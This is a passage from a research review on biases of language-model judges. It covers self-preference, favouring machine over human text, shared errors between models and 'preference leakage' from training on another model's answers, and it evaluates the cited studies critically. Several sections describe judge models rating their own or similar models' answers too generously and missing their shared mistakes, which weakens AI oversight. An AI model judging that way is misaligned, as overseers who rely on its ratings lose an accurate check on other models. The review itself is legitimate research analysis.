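The reduction is hard to interpret because of how the score is measured. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad will choose its own about half the time. If the panel chooses those answers only 30% of the time because they are worse, the judge scores 20 points without favoring its own work. Rewriting by a stronger model may also improve the weaker answers, which would move the panel's rate toward 50% and shrink the score even if style had never affected the judge's choices. The two small models had by far the highest scores, which fits this reading. Rewriting also removes clues to authorship and, as noted earlier, changes perplexity.

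The same problem affects the study's comparison of base and post-trained models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points and the post-trained version only 0.2, whereas a standard learned in post-training would predict an increase. But a base model that judges poorly would also get a high score, so the result is better evidence that post-training doesn't have to increase own-model preference than that base models are strongly biased.

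Two studies of creative ideas come closer to testing the general preference for machine text, because they compare it with human text. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026), 81 students and GPT-4o suggested unusual uses for a shoe and a fork. Three automatic systems scored the originality of all 4,813 ideas. The researchers then cut each idea down to its core and had the systems score the ideas again. For example, a paragraph about filling a shoe with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake became "portable Zen garden".

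They report results separately for the more creative and less creative halves of the students. The table shows the simple average of the two halves, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Scoring system | Full idea, GPT-4o | Full idea, students | Core idea, GPT-4o | Core idea, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 2.63 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.72 | 2.06 | 2.41 |

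All three systems favored GPT-4o's full ideas. When the ideas were reduced to their core, GPT-4o as a judge favored the students' ideas, CLAUS scored the two equally, and OCSAI still leaned toward GPT-4o's. Domanti and colleagues go further and say that the preference disappeared, because the more creative half of the students now ranked first with every system. But each system's own scores determined which students belonged to that half, so the comparison is biased toward the students. With OCSAI, that half's lead over GPT-4o was also only marginally significant.

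Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, made a gentler change by rewording seven models' answers to be less verbose while keeping the ideas. Across four scoring tools, the models' median lead in originality over 30 people fell from 1.46 to 0.80 standard deviations, so almost half of the lead depended on wording.

Both studies removed detail and length along with style, so they don't show that a judge rewards participial clauses or nominalizations. People also didn't score the shortened ideas, so we can't tell whether detail impresses human raters just as easily.

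The scoring tools also raise a problem for this explanation. CLAUS uses an encoder, the kind of model used in search, and was trained on human ratings of ideas. It never learned to write as an assistant, but it also scored GPT-4o's wording higher. So a judge can reward a style without having learned to write in it. CLAUS may have learned from the ratings that longer and more detailed ideas tend to be better, a shortcut like those of the search rankers and reward models.

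### Whether the results conflict

Nik Khah and Bahreini found almost no growth in the preference for predictable writing, while in the rewriting experiments, wording affected the scores considerably. These results are compatible because style and predictability are different. Perplexity averages over every token in a text, regardless of why each token was easy or hard to predict. A judge could reward detail or a confident tone regardless of a text's perplexity. Two texts can also have the same perplexity and very different styles.

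Experiments that rewrite a text show that a fully trained judge responds to the text's form, but not when in training it began to do so. Only a comparison with the base model can show that. The one study that followed judges through every stage of training found no clear shift in their preferences toward the writing that training had produced. The claim that post-training changes how models write is well supported. The claim that it also leads judges to prefer that writing has little direct support so far, and the evidence against it comes from two small model families.

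### How far a learned style reaches other companies' text

If a judge applies its own learned style as a standard, it should favor text from another company's model to the extent that the two styles overlap. Nik Khah and Bahreini's data give a rough idea of the overlap. For each of two model families, they measured how much more predictable each story was to the post-trained model than to its base model. The two families' increases had a correlation of 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's, so much of what post-training makes familiar is common to both.

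A substantial part of the change is specific to each model family. After the researchers subtracted the other family's score for each story, about two-thirds of the change across OLMo-2's training stages remained, and a little under half of Zephyr's. Other measurements also show that each model has its own style. A classifier trained on Reinhart and colleagues' 66 linguistic features identified the writer of a text, out of people and six models, 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters when mapped by style, even though the models were asked to imitate human authors.

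A judge that learned its standard in post-training should rate its own text highest, text from models in its family nearly as high, text from other companies' assistants somewhat lower, and plain human text lowest. In contests between models, judges favored their own family by a few points, which fits this order. The product listings fit less well, since the judges chose one another's listings almost as often as their own. The explanation fits that result only if judges respond mainly to features that assistants share, such as formality and smooth, detailed sentences, and hardly at all to each model's characteristic words.

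In the main experiment by Nik Khah and Bahreini, every judge read only stories from the other company's model family. The writers and judges had all gone through post-training, but the judges showed no measurable preference for the more predictable stories. Because no judge read stories from its own family, the experiment can't show whether training makes a judge favor that family.

Newer models allow another test. Clark and colleagues found that recent assistants write differently from older ones and vary considerably among themselves. If a judge's standard is the style it learned, a 2024 judge should favor 2026 prose less than a 2026 judge does, even when human readers rate the two generations of prose equally. If both judges favor the new prose equally, their preference must come from something that predates the style either learned.

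## Why models from different companies write and judge alike

A judge model that favors predictable text, or text in the style it learned, will favor another company's model over human writers only to the extent that the two models share traits that human writing lacks. If every model and every person compared time to a river, the comparison would give the other model no advantage.

### How similar the answers are

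In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used an OpenAI encoder to turn every answer into a vector, then measured the similarity between answers by comparing the vectors' directions. The similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and close to 0 if their directions are unrelated.

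The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues point out that this comparison gives only a sense of the scale. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a rough length, whoever writes them.

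*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison. It used the original study's answers from 43 models to measure how similar two answers to the same request are when their ideas differ, as with metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models are hardly more alike than these answers with different ideas, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are clearly more alike.

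Another of the original tests counted how many models had written the 50 most similar answers to each request. The average was about eight. The count would be one if each model wrote in its own way, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The models therefore overlap but remain partly distinct.

Neither study has human answers for comparison. In the original data, models asked for a metaphor about time compared it to a river in 90.2% of their answers, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

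The similarity scores also measure content far more than style. When the requests differed, two answers by the same model scored 0.111 and two by different models scored 0.109, so a model's style barely affects the score unless the topic is the same. This limits what the scores can explain about the product listings in Laurito and colleagues' study, where all the models had to describe the same features.

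### Shared errors and shared preferences

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They measured resemblance by how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong answer. Accurate models often agree just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

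similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and each question has four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives each option.

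Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families marked other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The largest Qwen2.5 judge, with 72 billion parameters, accepted 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and Llama had scored 51%. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84 across all the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

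The shared errors described earlier can make a judge favor another company's model even if style plays no role. But the correlations include models from the judge's own family, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores.

They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their errors, and the trend was stronger among post-trained models. If this trend continues, a judge from one company will become less able to catch the mistakes of another company's model.

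Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, looked for shared preferences about web pages. They built search engines on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. For each query, the model received five pages and wrote an answer citing them. The researchers picked the two pages that differed most in how much they contributed to the answer and had a language model explain the difference. Language models then merged thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules for each engine.

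The three engines shared 79% to 84% of these rules, and Żatuchin puts the extra gain from engine-specific rules at only 1% to 8%. Engines used pages more after they were rewritten to follow the rules, so the rules describe real preferences. However, some of the overlap could come from the language models that wrote the rules, because they may describe different preferences in similar words. The rules also concern which pages a model uses in an answer, and people may share many of these preferences. The study is therefore stronger evidence of shared preferences in general than of a shared preference for machine text.

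### Overlapping training data

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that companies train their models on much of the same text, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This overlap could make one model's output easy for another to predict.

Sun and colleagues' own experiment fits this view. They trained a classifier to tell whether Llama, Gemma, Qwen or Mistral had written a text. It was right 87.3% of the time for the base versions and 96.3% for the post-trained versions. For Llama and Qwen alone, the figures were 81.7% and 97.8%. This suggests that post-training makes the models' writing less alike. But the base models were continuing web text while the post-trained models were answering requests, so the difference may come partly from the task.

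Shared training data alone can't explain a preference for machine text, because most of that data is human writing. Something else must set machine text apart, such as the models' tendency to choose likely tokens or a style they learn in post-training.

Some of the shared data may also be machine-written. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, people have published large amounts of chatbot text online, and later models may learn from it. Jiang and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the similarities they found, but they didn't test it. If it is the main cause, judges should most favor the chatbots whose text is most common on the web, and models trained only on older text should not have the preference. But the search rankers described earlier, most of which derive from a 2018 model and learned relevance from a 2016 dataset, also favored machine text. So models can develop such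 a preference without learning from chatbot text on the web, though that text could strengthen it in newer chat models.

### Training on another model's answers

Companies can also copy a style directly by training one model, the student, on answers written by another. If the model that wrote those answers later acts as a judge, it may favor the student because the student has learned its habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this effect preference leakage. They define three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training answers:

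- **Same model.** The judge wrote the answers itself.
- **Inheritance.** One of the two models was built from the other or trained on its outputs.
- **Same family.** They are different versions or sizes from one family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the copies' responses to two standard sets of questions. Because the copies started as base models, they had not already learned an assistant style from another model.

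The researchers' score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. For each student,

leakage = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

They then average the result over the two students. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 60% of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above it, so the leakage is 10/50, or 20%. The calculation for Gemini's student gives the same result. For evenly matched students, the score therefore equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points.

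| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o thus favored a model built by Mistral or Alibaba after that model had been trained on GPT-4o's answers. The near-zero scores in the last row could mean that those two judges were impartial. But because the score only detects disagreement between judges, they could also mean that GPT-4o and Llama taught similar styles and favored both equally. This would be expected if OpenAI's and Meta's models share preferences that Gemini 1.5 doesn't fully share, but the experiment can't confirm it.

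Li and colleagues tested weaker relationships between judge and student, using Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini. When one student wrote the training answers for a second, the original teachers' preference score for the second student was still 19% to 22%. A company's model could therefore pick up GPT-4o's style from the answers of another model trained on GPT-4o's output. The score was 8.9% when the judges were from the same family as the teachers and a similar generation, and 2.8% when they were older models from that family. Mixing the teacher's answers with other data reduced the effect roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

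When asked to identify their students, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time. The students' answers therefore carried traces of their teachers that affected the judges, even though the judges couldn't identify the source. Tests that ask models to recognize their own writing miss this kind of effect.

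To find out what the traces were, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers. In a rerun with a newer Gemini judge, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after removing the style, to 9.8% after removing the formatting, and to 11.2% after changing the wording. For the Llama and Gemini pair, style and formatting again mattered more than wording, but removing either lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. As in other rewriting experiments, the changes may also have altered the quality of the answers.

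Most companies don't disclose their training data, so it is hard to determine how often they train on rivals' answers. Li and colleagues used public rankings to check whether GPT-4 favors Vicuna, an open model that they class as its student. GPT-4 ranked three versions of Vicuna an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did, which is a small difference in a small sample. Jiang and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models tend to resemble models outside their own family more than most models do, which would make sense if many companies had trained on their answers. But Alibaba's commercial Qwen models had the same tendency, and wide copying is only one possible reason for it.

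### Similar instructions to raters

Companies might also produce similar assistants without copying one another if they ask raters for the same things. A common standard is that answers should be helpful, honest and harmless. Raters who follow similar instructions would reward similar prose even if their own tastes differed.

In another part of their experiment, Li and colleagues trained students on human-written examples, then on the judges' choices between pairs of answers. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that had imitated the judges' answers. Learning from a judge's choices therefore had some effect, but much less than learning from its prose. One round of training on a small model only roughly approximates what companies do, and the choices came from language models instead of people. Still, the result suggests that similar instructions would need to act over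 much more training to make models as alike as copied answers can.

### How a model can be identifiable and still resemble the others

A classifier can easily tell models apart, which is the strongest evidence against a single shared style. Sun and colleagues trained one on 10,000 answers from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified which model wrote new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the words in each answer, so much of the difference between models is in which words they use. It stayed above 90% when another model had rephrased or translated the answers, so some of the difference is also in their content.

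A classifier can identify which model wrote a text by combining many tiny differences. Suppose two models differ on 400 unrelated features, such as how often they use particular words, and the average difference on each feature is only a fifth of a standard deviation. A classifier using one feature would be right about 54% of the time. The combined difference grows with the square root of the number of features, so with all 400 it is 0.2 × √400, or 4 standard deviations, and the classifier would be right almost 98% of the time. The two models could still be far closer to each other than either is to a human writer.

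A judge's preferences can also have a large shared part and a small distinctive part. The Bradley–Terry formula from the discussion of reward models shows how these would appear in different tests. If features common to all assistants gave any machine text a lead of 1.24 points over human text, the judge would choose another company's text over the human one 77.5% of the time, the rate at which the models in Laurito and colleagues' study chose one another's product listings. The judge might also give another 0.27 points to text with the distinctive features of its own model or family.

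| Comparison | Judge's lead for the first text | First text chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's text against human text | 1.24 | 77.5% |
| Own or related text against human text | 1.51 | 81.9% |
| Own or related text against another company's text | 0.27 | 56.7% |

The same 0.27 points add 4.4 percentage points when the opponent is human and 6.7 when it is another model. The 6.7 figure is the average same-family lift that Awuni and colleagues measured. Żatuchin couldn't rule out an advantage of up to 5.3 percentage points for a model's own product listings, so an advantage of 4.4 is compatible with that result too. The family effects found when models compete with one another are therefore compatible with the lack of a clear own-model advantage in comparisons with human text.

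Features that models share lead a judge to prefer machine text in general, while distinctive features lead it to prefer text from its own model or family only if it rewards them. Being able to identify a model by its distinctive features doesn't show that a judge rewards them. The judges studied by Chae and colleagues chose sentences in recognizable ways but didn't, on average, prefer their own choices. Nik Khah and Bahreini likewise found both a common chatbot style and a family-specific one, but no clear growth in the judges' preference for predictable stories.

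### Whether styles are converging

Recent studies disagree about whether machine writing is becoming less varied. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared news text by people with text by early base models and by assistants released up to 2024. The human text stayed equally varied over time, while the assistants' grammar and especially their vocabulary were less varied than in the text by people or the older base models. Only the newer models had gone through post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of post-training. *SlopBench* (2026) sampled current models repeatedly and found every model more varied than its human reference text.

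Two assistants could each become more repetitive without becoming more alike, if they settled on different phrases. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found both shared and individual habits in 13 models. All 13 overused "However" at the start of a sentence, by an average of 332%, but only seven used "delve into" more than eleven times as often as the baseline. On average, the models departed from the baseline on 19.9 of the 24 features tested. Post-trained models departed from it no less than the others, so post-training may not be the only source of the habits that models share.

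Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in one of the few studies that can be compared with an older result. The newer models likened time to a river in 80.5% of their answers, while the 43 older models did so in 90.2%. The prompts differed slightly, and five of the newer models often listed several metaphors, so the drop isn't evidence that models are diverging. Among the newer models' answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The average similarity between a model's own answers was about 0.8 in both studies, so the newer models seem to repeat themselves about as much as the older ones did.
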